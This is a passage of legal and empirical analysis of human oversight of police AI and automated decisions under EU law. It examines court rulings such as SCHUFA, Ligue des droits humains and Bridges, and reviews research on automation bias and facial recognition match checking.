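Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions in general, and Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive restricts them in policing and criminal justice. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) explained when each law applies in *Ligue des droits humains*, a case about airline passenger data. The Directive applies when a competent authority, such as a police force, processes personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. The GDPR applies when the same force processes personal data for other purposes. Software that scores arrested suspects therefore falls under Article 11, while software that scores applicants for police jobs falls under Article 22.

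| | Article 11, Law Enforcement Directive | Article 22, GDPR | Article 14, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Police and criminal justice authorities, through national law | Companies and public bodies, including police outside crime work | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with an adverse legal effect or another significant effect on a person | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Any high-risk system, whoever takes the decision |
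| Exceptions | A law that authorises the decision and provides safeguards | Such a law, a contract that makes the decision necessary, or explicit consent | None for high-risk systems |
| Right of the person affected | At least human intervention | At least human intervention, a chance to give their view and to contest the decision | None |

Police cannot rely on a suspect's consent to an automated decision, although a company can sometimes rely on a customer's. Article 11 also prohibits profiling that discriminates against people on the basis of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, health or biometric data. Automated decisions may use such data only with suitable safeguards. An effect can be significant without being a punishment, so a low danger score that leaves a victim without police protection could count.

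As worded, Articles 11 and 22 offer little protection against reviews like the sergeant's. Both restrict decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a force could argue that each of the sixty clicks was a human decision. Neither article specifies the training, time or information a reviewer needs, or requires the supplier to build a usable screen. They may also not cover software that influences a case without deciding anything about a person, such as the tool that gave the sister's video 22 out of 100. The AI Act goes further, because it also covers high-risk systems that only inform a decision. Article 14 requires the supplier to design for oversight, and Article 26(2) requires the force to give overseers the necessary training and support, though neither sets a minimum time for each case.

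Article 14 of the AI Act does not prohibit automated decisions. Even if a provider builds a system that people can oversee, a police force can let it decide alone if other law allows this. (Another provision of the AI Act forbids police to take decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on a remote biometric identification.) Article 14 also gives suspects no right to have a person look at their case, and it covers only high-risk AI. Number plate readers are not high-risk, but Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive would apply if software automatically issued a criminal penalty to a driver whose car it had recorded, even if the software followed fixed rules and contained no AI.

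Article 11 also applies now. For software covered by the AI Act's grace period, it may remain the main rule on human involvement until August 2030.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, makes it harder to rely on token human review. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), it was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22 of the GDPR.

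A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay by comparing them with others who share their characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

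Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The Court of Justice held that a score can meet all three conditions by itself if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score was too low. The score therefore played a determining role, and producing it already counted as the decision.

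The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would escape the rules on automated decisions and would not have to explain the logic of its score. The bank usually could not explain it either, because it lacked the information. Calculating such a score is therefore prohibited unless an exception in Article 22 applies.

Article 11 uses similar terms, so a court could well apply this reasoning to police. If prosecutors sought detention in almost every case where the software recommended it, the recommendation might itself count as the decision, and it would then be unlawful unless a law authorised it and provided safeguards. The comparison is closest when one body calculates the score and another acts on it, as when a national unit scores suspects for local forces. A force that does both cannot as easily shift responsibility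 to another body, but it may still be unable to explain a score if its supplier keeps the weights secret.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, conclude that an organisation could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be taking automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. On their reading of *SCHUFA*, a decision is automated if the automated result was decisive, even if the person responsible had real power to depart from it. This goes a little further than the judgment, because the Court did not examine what powers the bank's staff had. The EU's data protection authorities were more optimistic in 2021, when they suggested that qualified human oversight could ensure compliance with Article 22. It could do so if the overseers' own assessment affected the results, but training them to be aware of automation bias would not be enough if they still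 followed almost every score.

### *Ligue des droits humains*: reviewing each hit

In *Ligue des droits humains*, the Court of Justice dealt with human review in a system for detecting serious crime. Under the EU's Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive, airlines send booking data to a national passenger information unit. Software compares the data with databases and with criteria the unit has set in advance. Staff must review each hit individually before the unit may pass it to the police or another competent authority. Belgium's constitutional court asked whether this mass screening was compatible with the rights to privacy and data protection.

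The judges cited figures from a European Commission working document. In 2018 and 2019, individual review showed that the software had been wrong about at least five of every six people it identified. A reviewer who approved every hit would have passed on all of those errors. These reviewers, unlike the sergeant, seem to have rejected hits in large numbers. The figures can't show how many wrong hits they missed, because a hit counted as wrong only if a reviewer found it wrong.

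The Court upheld the Directive, but only on a strict reading. It accepted that the errors did not make the system unsuitable for fighting terrorism and serious crime, because screening had already identified passengers who posed a risk. But it held that the system's suitability essentially depended on the human review working properly. It therefore set out in some detail what the review had to involve:

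- Member states must give reviewers clear and precise rules, and the unit must set objective criteria for checking both the hit and whether the processing discriminates.
- The unit may not pass on a hit if the review yields nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion, or if there is reason to believe that the result is discriminatory.
- The unit must document the processing, including the individual review, so that others can check whether it was lawful.
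- The authority that receives the hit must take the reviewer's finding into account and, where applicable, prefer it to the software's result.

The last requirement comes from the Court's reading of a provision in the PNR Directive that bars adverse decisions taken "only by reason of" automated processing. Article 11 is worded very similarly. If the Court read it the same way, a sergeant who approved a recommendation would need to have made a finding that a prosecutor could weigh against the score, and the prosecutor could not simply note the approval.

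The Court also linked human review to the passenger's ability to go to court. Passengers must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to bring a challenge, though the authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves at that stage. Once a case is in court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs work, and so must the passenger, except where state security is under threat.

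For this reason, among others, the Court ruled out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention or review. It reasoned that if nobody can tell why a program produced a hit, individual review may become pointless and the passenger may lose an effective remedy. The prohibition rests on the word "pre-determined" in the PNR Directive, so it does not automatically extend to other police software. Its wording also would not cover a model that stays fixed after training. The concern about opacity is broader because it rests on the right to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

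### *Bridges*: a human check does not replace knowledge of the system

*R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), a ruling by the English Court of Appeal, concerned live facial recognition. Tomlinson (2020) describes the case as the first successful legal challenge to the technology. The ruling doesn't bind courts in the EU, but the judges applied a British statute on police data that was based on the Law Enforcement Directive.

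South Wales Police used cameras to compare passers-by with watchlists of 400 to 800 people. It may have scanned around 500,000 faces over some 50 deployments. When the software reported a possible match, an officer compared the two images. If the officer thought they showed the same person, nearby colleagues could stop that person. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, complained about two deployments in Cardiff. At one, in a shopping street in December 2017, two of the software's ten proposed matches were wrong. The judgment records that officers did not intervene in one of those two cases, which suggests that they did in the other, despite the officer's check.

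The lower court had been impressed by this "human failsafe" when it rejected the claim that the force had breached its equality duty. That duty requires British public bodies to consider in advance how their policies may affect groups such as women and ethnic minorities. The Court of Appeal disagreed because the duty concerns the process a public body follows, so a later check of individual matches could not satisfy it. The judges added that people also make mistakes, especially when identifying strangers, and that English judges routinely warn juries about this. More fundamentally, the force had never tried to find out whether its software was biased.

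The force relied on an officer's analysis of 290 alerts, of which 208 were false, and the officer saw no bias. Among the alerts for women, 82 per cent were false, compared with 66 per cent for men, although two women on the watchlists with very generic features accounted for a number of the false alerts. The Court of Appeal replied that these figures could not show whether the software was biased, because nobody knew how many women and men had walked past the cameras. There were 84 false alerts for women and 124 for men. The software would have wrongly flagged men at a higher rate if the cameras had scanned equal numbers of each, but women at a higher rate if they had scanned twice as many men as women. The force could not find out which was true because, to protect people's privacy, it deleted the data of those who triggered no alert.

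The manufacturer said it had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and on a wide range of ethnicities, but it would not release the details. The judges found this refusal commercially understandable, but held that the police force still had to meet its own duty, which it could not delegate. Running the deployments as a trial did not help the force's case, because the judges thought the information was, if anything, more important before and during a trial.

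Bridges also won on privacy. The Court of Appeal declared that the surveillance was not "in accordance with the law", because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. As a result, the force's data protection impact assessment (DPIA) was defective. It did not properly cover the risks to people's rights and freedoms or the measures to address them, both of which the statute required. The officer who compared the images could not have remedied these defects, because that check began only after an alert, when the cameras had already scanned everyone in range.

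### What a court would probably ask of a police overseer

What follows is inference, because none of these rulings interprets Article 14. One concerns a private credit agency, another concerns special rules for airline passengers, and the third comes from outside the EU. Together they still suggest how a judge might examine the sergeant's sixty approvals.

After *SCHUFA*, a judge would probably start with how often the sergeant had departed from the software, and why. A high rate of agreement would not be conclusive, since an accurate tool would produce one too, so the judge would need to know what the sergeant had looked at besides the score. *Ligue des droits humains* suggests that the review should follow written criteria and produce a finding that makes sense without the score, such as one based on facts in the file that point to a risk of reoffending.

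The force would need records to prove any of this. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision will rarely show automation bias and that staging an experiment afterwards would be slow and expensive. They expect courts to rely on experts who examine working conditions, including the time stamps on each decision. Sixty approvals a few seconds apart would be hard to defend, but slow approvals would prove little if the screen contained no information that could have revealed the dropped charges.

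The judge might then examine the force's conduct. Following *Bridges*, the force might have to show that it had checked the software for errors and bias, or had someone independent do so, rather than simply accepting the supplier's assurances. It would also have to take responsibility for the workload and the missing case records, since the sergeant chose neither.

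## Automation bias, attention and the overseer's own prejudice

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its performance justifies. It causes errors only when the machine makes a mistake. A high rate of agreement with software, such as the sergeant's sixty approvals, does not prove automation bias.

### Errors of commission and omission

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice without checking it or despite contradictory information. An examiner using the tool that scores digital evidence would make this error by accepting the score of 22 for the sister's genuine video while the phone with the original file lay on the desk. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The examiner would make this error by never looking at a forged bank statement because the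 tool raised no alarm about it.

Article 14(4)(b) describes automation bias as a tendency to rely or over-rely on "the output produced" by a system. This clearly covers errors of commission, and it also covers errors of omission if the tool scores every file, since a reassuring score is an output. If a tool only raises alarms, a supplier could argue that silence is not an output, but that reading would exclude omissions, one of the two kinds of error psychologists include in the term.

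An examiner with good reason to trust a tool that is right 95 times in 100 will occasionally be misled, and such a mistake is not necessarily a sign of bias. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people who work with AI, describes good reliance as calibrated, meaning that trust matches how reliable the automation is in the situation at hand. An examiner who trusts the tool with original files but not with forwarded ones is well calibrated.

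Asking for the person's own judgement first is one way to isolate the machine's influence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes a measure of how often people abandon a correct judgement after seeing a wrong output. If the examiner first calls the video genuine and changes this to "manipulated" after seeing the 22, the tool very probably caused the error.

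Confirmation bias can look like automation bias from outside. An investigator who already thinks the sister is lying may welcome a score of 22 but would have dismissed a score of 90, whereas someone with automation bias would follow either score. Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. An examiner who rejected every score would never follow a wrong one, which is why *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends testing whether people leave correct outputs alone as well as whether they catch errors.

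### The flight simulator experiment

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had a computer aid with people who did not. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students flew a simple simulator, using a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Over eight flights they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

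Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), compared with 0.18 (3 per cent) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed, on average, 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 per cent), although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Only one of these students followed none of the wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six.

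The two accounts seem to disagree about which group did better. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, it was the students without an aid, but in the NASA report they gave about 84 correct responses out of 100, against 89 for students with an aid. The abstract may refer only to the events that the aid failed to announce. Students with the aid missed about two more events and followed about four wrong instructions, but they got about 11 more of the 88 routine events right, which more than made up for those errors.

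Police sergeants using a reoffending score might likewise make better decisions on average and still detain some suspects they would have released without the software. The average improvement would not show that oversight works, because oversight is supposed to catch the cases where the software is wrong.

### Why people stop checking

Checking takes effort up front and helps only if the machine turns out to be wrong. In the simulator, the joystick task needed constant attention, and every look at the gauges interrupted it, so waiting for the aid's announcement was easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as coming from AI when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. If examiners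 are asked for written reasons only when they reject a software-generated score, rejecting it also takes extra effort.

*Stuck on Suggestions* reports that earlier studies conflict on whether time pressure also causes automation bias, and suggests that the effect may depend on the task. Halving the sergeant's caseload would make proper checks possible, but the force could not assume that they would happen.

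Trust can also grow through experience. A sergeant might open the case file behind each of the first fifty recommendations and find nothing wrong, then open every fifth file, and eventually only those behind surprising recommendations. Each step seems reasonable, but a sergeant who opens fewer files also finds fewer errors, so the software's record looks better than it is. If an update then makes the software count dropped charges as convictions, the sergeant may not find out for months.

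The simulator results complicate this explanation. Students with the aid relied on it even though they underestimated it, guessing on average that it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a sergeant could be sceptical of the software and still leave the checking to it.

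People may also check in ways that could never reveal the error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. Participants who missed a defect were often very confident. Some ran generic checks, and others found evidence of a defect but misread it. Similarly, an examiner who confirms a video's date and length has not checked whether compression caused the low score.

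### When errors are rare

People are bad at spotting things that rarely appear. Wolfe and colleagues studied this in the laboratory in 2005, after research in radiology had raised the concern. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people missed a much larger share of targets as the targets became rarer, and later studies found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92 per cent of targets that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

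Researchers disagree about why people miss targets more often when targets are rare. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many misses to haste, because people answer faster when targets are rare and can often correct themselves if given the chance. But slowing people down does not reliably help. According to Becker and colleagues, the effect persisted when experimenters made people wait before answering and when they showed people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. Planting known targets and giving feedback on them reduced misses, though mainly for targets that resembled the planted ones.

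A newer explanation for why people miss rare targets is that their attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search 1,420 images for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 per cent of the images for one group and in 50 per cent for the other. After a quarter of the images, participants said whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the tendency to miss targets more often when they were rare. The participants worked unsupervised on their own computers, where attention may drift more easily than in a police station, but an overseer's screen can also be monotonous.

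Looking for a T is much simpler than looking for mistakes in a reoffending score, so applying these results to overseers is an inference. If the inference holds, overseers will catch a smaller share of errors as software becomes more accurate. Suppose an old evidence tool gets 100 of every 1,000 files wrong and the examiner catches 80 of those errors. A new tool gets only 10 wrong, but because errors are rare, the examiner catches only 4. The new tool is still safer, with 6 uncaught errors instead of 20. But a provider who measured the examiner's 80 per cent success rate in a trial with many errors would expect the new tool to leave 2 uncaught errors instead of 6.

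Adding more checkers may not solve this. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who see the same small share of positive cases can develop the same bias, so their errors do not cancel out. This matters for the two-person check of face matches under Article 14(5), which relies on the second person catching some of what the first misses.

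### How far the laboratory results apply to professionals

Many of these participants were students or paid online workers with little at stake. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four others. The participants in those four were all experts doing tasks that fitted their work. In five of the nine, they were online workers doing tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for the bias was much weaker in the studies that found it among experts doing realistic work.

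Laboratory figures such as the 65 per cent from the simulator may therefore overstate the problem in a forensic unit, where an examiner knows the subject and may have to defend the result in court. They may be more accurate for a sergeant who approves scores in a field outside police training and never learns how the cases turned out.

### When the combination does worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the difference between two averages in standard deviations), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). This loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27) for tasks that involved choosing between set options, as most police decisions about a score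 do.

The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI alone outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Two tasks from a single study illustrate the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in images | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |
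| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The hotel reviews show that excessive trust cannot explain every loss of accuracy. If participants had accepted every verdict, they would have matched the AI's score of 73 per cent. They scored lower because they rejected more correct verdicts than wrong ones. A power to override the AI, like the one Article 14(4)(d) requires, improves accuracy only if overseers can tell which outputs to reject.

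Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's automated update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), found the same pattern for generative AI in an almost entirely different set of 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers made only small checks. Many police scores do not come from generative AI, so the older analysis is probably the closer comparison for them.

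The two analyses differ on explanations. In the 2024 analysis, adding an explanation to the AI's output made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but the researchers caution that other features of the experiments could account for this. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong recommendations. An explanation that helps the examiner interpret a score, as Article 14(4)(c) requires, could therefore also make a wrong score more persuasive.

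These findings do not show that police should let software decide alone, because the experiments mostly measured performance on a set task, and human oversight also serves to protect rights. Results in both analyses varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular police tool. A force would first need to know whether its officers or its software made better decisions alone, and few forces are likely to have measured this.

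### Overseers who bring their own bias

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and decide how much of a loan to repay, and trained models to predict how well each person would do. Each professional then made twelve choices between two of these people, presented as job or loan applicants. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

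One group decided without AI. Another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the third had a "generic" AI that favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the generic AI, they favoured men and Germans, so as overseers they passed on the system's bias against women. With the fair AI, which did not take nationality into account, the gender bias disappeared but they still favoured Germans.

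Gaudeul and colleagues describe their participants' behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI, yet even when it graded one applicant two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. The AI's influence on each choice was fairly weak, but it was enough to reverse which gender the group favoured. A police force whose officers often disagreed with an AI's scores could therefore wrongly conclude that the scores did not affect whom they detained.

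The professionals' stated preferences for certain applicants influenced their choices about equally with and without AI. Interviews with 13 participants showed that they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Police officers work in a stricter hierarchy than bank staff, so they may be even less willing to reject a score that their superiors expect them to follow.

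The stakes were a few euros and no one actually received a job or a loan, so the size of these effects may not carry over to policing. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, nevertheless concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

### Does awareness reduce the bias?

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14(4)(b) is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They make three main criticisms: the provision requires only awareness of the bias, it puts the duty on the provider although the police force controls many of the causes, and a breach would be hard to prove.

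The first criticism is right about the wording. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will read it as requiring only a printed notice. They argue for a stricter reading, in which providers must take measures that make automation bias less likely and check that these work, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. No court has yet ruled on this, so a provider could still argue that a notice is enough.

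Skitka tested warnings in a second simulator experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and a second learned that they had to. A third group also had to check, but received an explanation of automation bias, its two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Out of six wrong instructions, the first group followed an average of 3.84, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. The explanation thus cut errors of commission by about a third compared with the first group's ordinary training, but it did not reduce errors of omission. Working in pairs had no effect on either kind of error, nor did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen.

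This is some evidence that warnings help, but those who received the full explanation still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions, minutes after hearing it. The explanation also came with practical advice, so awareness alone may achieve less. It did not reduce omissions, which makes sense because a wary person can question a wrong instruction but has nothing to question when the tool gives no prompt. A warning might lead the evidence examiner to look again at the 22, but probably not at the forged bank statement that the tool let through.

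People can also know the right rule and not apply it. Aviation Today (2000) describes a simulation in which researchers reminded pilots that they could check five other indicators to confirm an engine fire. Nearly all of them still shut down an engine after a single false message, though they later said that such a message was not enough to justify doing so. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals followed an AI they knew to be discriminatory as readily as the fair one. No group used the discriminatory AI without being warned about it, so the warning may have reduced how closely people followed it, but it clearly did not solve the problem.

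### Who controls the causes, and who has to prove what

The second criticism is that Article 14(4)(b) addresses only the provider, although the police force, as deployer, controls many of the factors linked to automation bias. The provider controls the screen and the instructions for use. The force controls workload, the choice of overseers and most of their training, and it decides who answers for a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that psychologists have linked all of these factors to automation bias. They propose reading Article 26(2) so that the "necessary" training and support include measures against automation bias wherever the force controls the causes.

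The mismatch is real, but the duty to support overseers already covers excessive workloads, even without their reading. Joint causes are harder to deal with. Suppose the supplier preselects the "approve" button and the force assigns each sergeant sixty cases per shift. The supplier can say that sergeants with twenty cases would notice the errors, and the force can say that a neutral screen would have made sixty manageable. Each choice might be defensible on its own, and the Act has no rule for dividing responsibility between them.

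The third criticism is that a failure to create awareness is hard to prove. Awareness is a state of mind, so Laux and Ruschemeier suggest treating the bias itself as evidence that the provider or the force failed to create awareness. But to show that someone wrongly followed a machine, a court must know what the right answer was. For the sister's video, the original file might show this. For a suspect whom a court detained because of a high score, nobody can observe whether he would have reoffended if released. Discrimination is even harder to prove, because a provider's statistical test of fairness may differ from what equality law requires.

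Laux and Ruschemeier expect experts to examine time stamps, but these may also be misleading. Dewis and colleagues found that people whose minds were wandering took longer to report that no target was present. A slow approval can therefore come from an overseer who was thinking about something else.

These difficulties affect lawsuits over past decisions more than supervision of products. On the stricter reading, an authority could ask the provider for tests in which overseers faced known errors, and treat the absence of any such test as a breach. It would not need to prove that a particular sergeant was biased. The tests would be convincing only if the errors were about as rare as in real use.

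Laux and Ruschemeier also object that automation bias is the only bias the Act names. They see this as a sign that legislators consider rejecting a correct output less serious than following a wrong one, and warn that providers may design systems that encourage people to reject outputs too often. In domestic violence cases, rejecting a correct high risk score can leave a victim without protection. An officer's own prejudice can also influence that decision. If officers disbelieved high scores mostly for victims of one nationality, a count of how often they followed the software would not reveal this pattern. The force would have to compare how often they rejected high scores for victims of each nationality.

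## Checking facial recognition matches and the two-person rule

The AI Act does not specify how many people must check the output of most high-risk systems, but Article 14(5) generally requires two for remote biometric identification. How much the second check helps depends on how the software finds a match and on what the first person passes on to the second.

### How a face search produces candidates

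Facial recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. Two photos of one person usually score higher than photos of two strangers, but a dark, ten-year-old picture of the right man can score lower than a sharp picture of someone who looks like him.

When an officer searches with the still of the burglar, the software ranks the force's photographs by similarity and shows the top few. If it always returns a fixed number of faces, it fills the list even when the police have never photographed the burglar. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) describes a United States government test with 1.6 million police photographs, in which leading programs placed the right person in the top ten for 80 to 97 per cent of targets. For the remaining targets, all ten faces belonged to other people.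 Even a list that includes the right person consists mostly of people who had nothing to do with the crime.

Live systems compare every passer-by with a watchlist and alert officers only when a score reaches a set threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more wanted people. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of live facial recognition in London, gives a minimum threshold of 0.64 for every deployment and watchlists of roughly 15,000 to 19,000 people. A score of 0.64 does not mean a 64 per cent chance of a match. A larger watchlist also creates more chances for error. If 100,000 people walk past cameras that search for 18,000 faces, the software makes 1.8 billion comparisons, and one error per 100 million would cause 18 false alerts.

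The two kinds of search also give the checker different problems. An officer who receives a live alert has seconds before the person disappears, but can go and look at them. An officer checking a candidate list has time, but often has to work from a poor image, and the software has chosen the faces on the list because they resemble that image.

### What Article 14(5) requires

Under Article 14(5), a police force may not act on an identification from the system unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule covers any "action or decision", so it applies to visiting a suspect's home as well as to arresting them. If either person does not confirm the match, the force cannot act on it, though it can still act on other evidence, such as a fingerprint.

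Formally, the two-person rule is a requirement for the oversight measures that the provider builds in or specifies. The provider could lock the "send to patrol" button until two users have each entered a finding, or describe the double check in the instructions for use, which the force must follow under Article 26(1). Either way, the force must help enforce the rule, because software cannot stop one officer from borrowing a colleague's login.

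Recital 73 describes a fairly light check. The two people may come from the same body or different ones, and one may be the system's operator. The officer who runs the burglary search and picks a man from the list can therefore count as the first checker. The check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it could be enough for the system to log the separate verifications automatically. The log entry replaces only paperwork, so two people must still verify the match rather than just click to confirm it.

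A supplier might also argue that a candidate list is not an "identification", since the officer, not the software, picks the suspect. That reading would remove the two-person check from most still-image searches. It is hard to reconcile with the Act, which puts searches run after the event in the same high-risk category as live ones.

### The exception for police

In the European Commission's current text, Article 14(5) also exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses from the two-person requirement if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. False matches in these uses are the most likely to lead to detention.

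Only EU or national law can exempt police from the two-person rule, so a police chief cannot waive it when a shift is short of staff. The Act does not specify whether such a law may exempt all police searches or must distinguish between them. The test is proportionality. A law that exempted only live alerts, where a wanted person may disappear during the second check, would therefore be easier to defend than one that also exempted searches of recordings, where a colleague can check the match the next morning. A force must check its own country's law to find out whether it needs one checker or two.

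The exception removes only the requirement that two people separately verify a match. An exempt force must still assign a competent overseer, and the supplier must still make a system that people can oversee, as the rest of Article 14 requires.

### Authorisation before the search

Some searches also need approval from a judge or similar authority, which decides whether police may search at all. The rules differ for live and later use. *The EU AI Act and Criminal Justice* (Solarczyk Krausová, 2026) sets out the procedure for live recognition in public places, and the European Commission's text of Article 26 covers later searches.

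| | Live use in public places, Article 5 | Later searches, Article 26(10) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A court or an independent administrative authority | A court, or an administrative authority whose binding decision a court can review |
| When police must apply | Before use, or within 24 hours of starting in urgent cases | Before use, or without undue delay and within 48 hours |
| Searches that need no authorisation | None | First identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence |
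| After a refusal | Police stop and delete all data, results and outputs | Police stop and delete the personal data linked to the search |

For live use, the request must show that the search is necessary, proportionate and limited in time and area. Police may look for a suspect this way only if the offence is listed in Annex II and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, which usually rules out shoplifters and vandals. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that national criminal law defines these offences, so practice may differ considerably between countries.

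Article 5 also allows police to use live recognition only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for, and only after a fundamental rights impact assessment. Police also need a national law that permits live use, which each member state may make stricter than the Act or choose not to pass. They must notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use.

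Police would normally need no authorisation under Article 26(10) to search for the burglar, because the officer has footage of the crime and wants to identify the man in it. They would need authorisation to then trace the named suspect through a week of recordings from the railway station. The exemption makes sense, since a judge could say little about a suspect nobody has identified, but it leaves the two checkers as the main safeguard before police visit someone on the candidate list.

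Article 26(10) prohibits untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of crime or a missing person, whether or not police need authorisation. The force must document each use in the police file, where a defence lawyer may be able to find the record, and must report on its searches every year. Member states may adopt stricter rules here too.

Both provisions also forbid decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person and rest solely on the system's output. "Solely" has the same weakness here as in Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive. Article 14(5) is stricter because it requires two people and covers steps with no legal effect, such as briefly questioning someone on the street. In a country that uses the exception, the ban on relying solely on the output becomes much more important.

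### How well people compare strangers' faces

Most people can recognise a friend in a bad photograph, so they may overestimate how well they can match strangers' faces. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, cite error rates of up to 20 per cent for unfamiliar faces, even with high-quality photographs taken in even light. People become more likely to mistake two different faces for the same person during a long session or under time pressure, and these errors can send police to the wrong person.

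White and colleagues tested people on candidate lists from real software. Participants saw a passport applicant's photo and eight faces that the software had selected from more than a million passport pictures. They had to find the applicant or decide that none of the eight matched. Half the lists contained the applicant. In the first experiment, 36 students answered correctly for only 45 per cent of adult applicants and 39 per cent of child applicants.

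A second experiment included 24 passport officers who checked such lists at work and had an average of eight years' service. They did no better than untrained people. Seven specialist examiners, who had more training and spent much of their working day comparing faces, outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points. The examiner group was small, and the task was hard because the two photos of each adult were taken almost ten years apart on average. But custody photographs can be just as old, and stills from a driveway camera are usually worse than passport photos.

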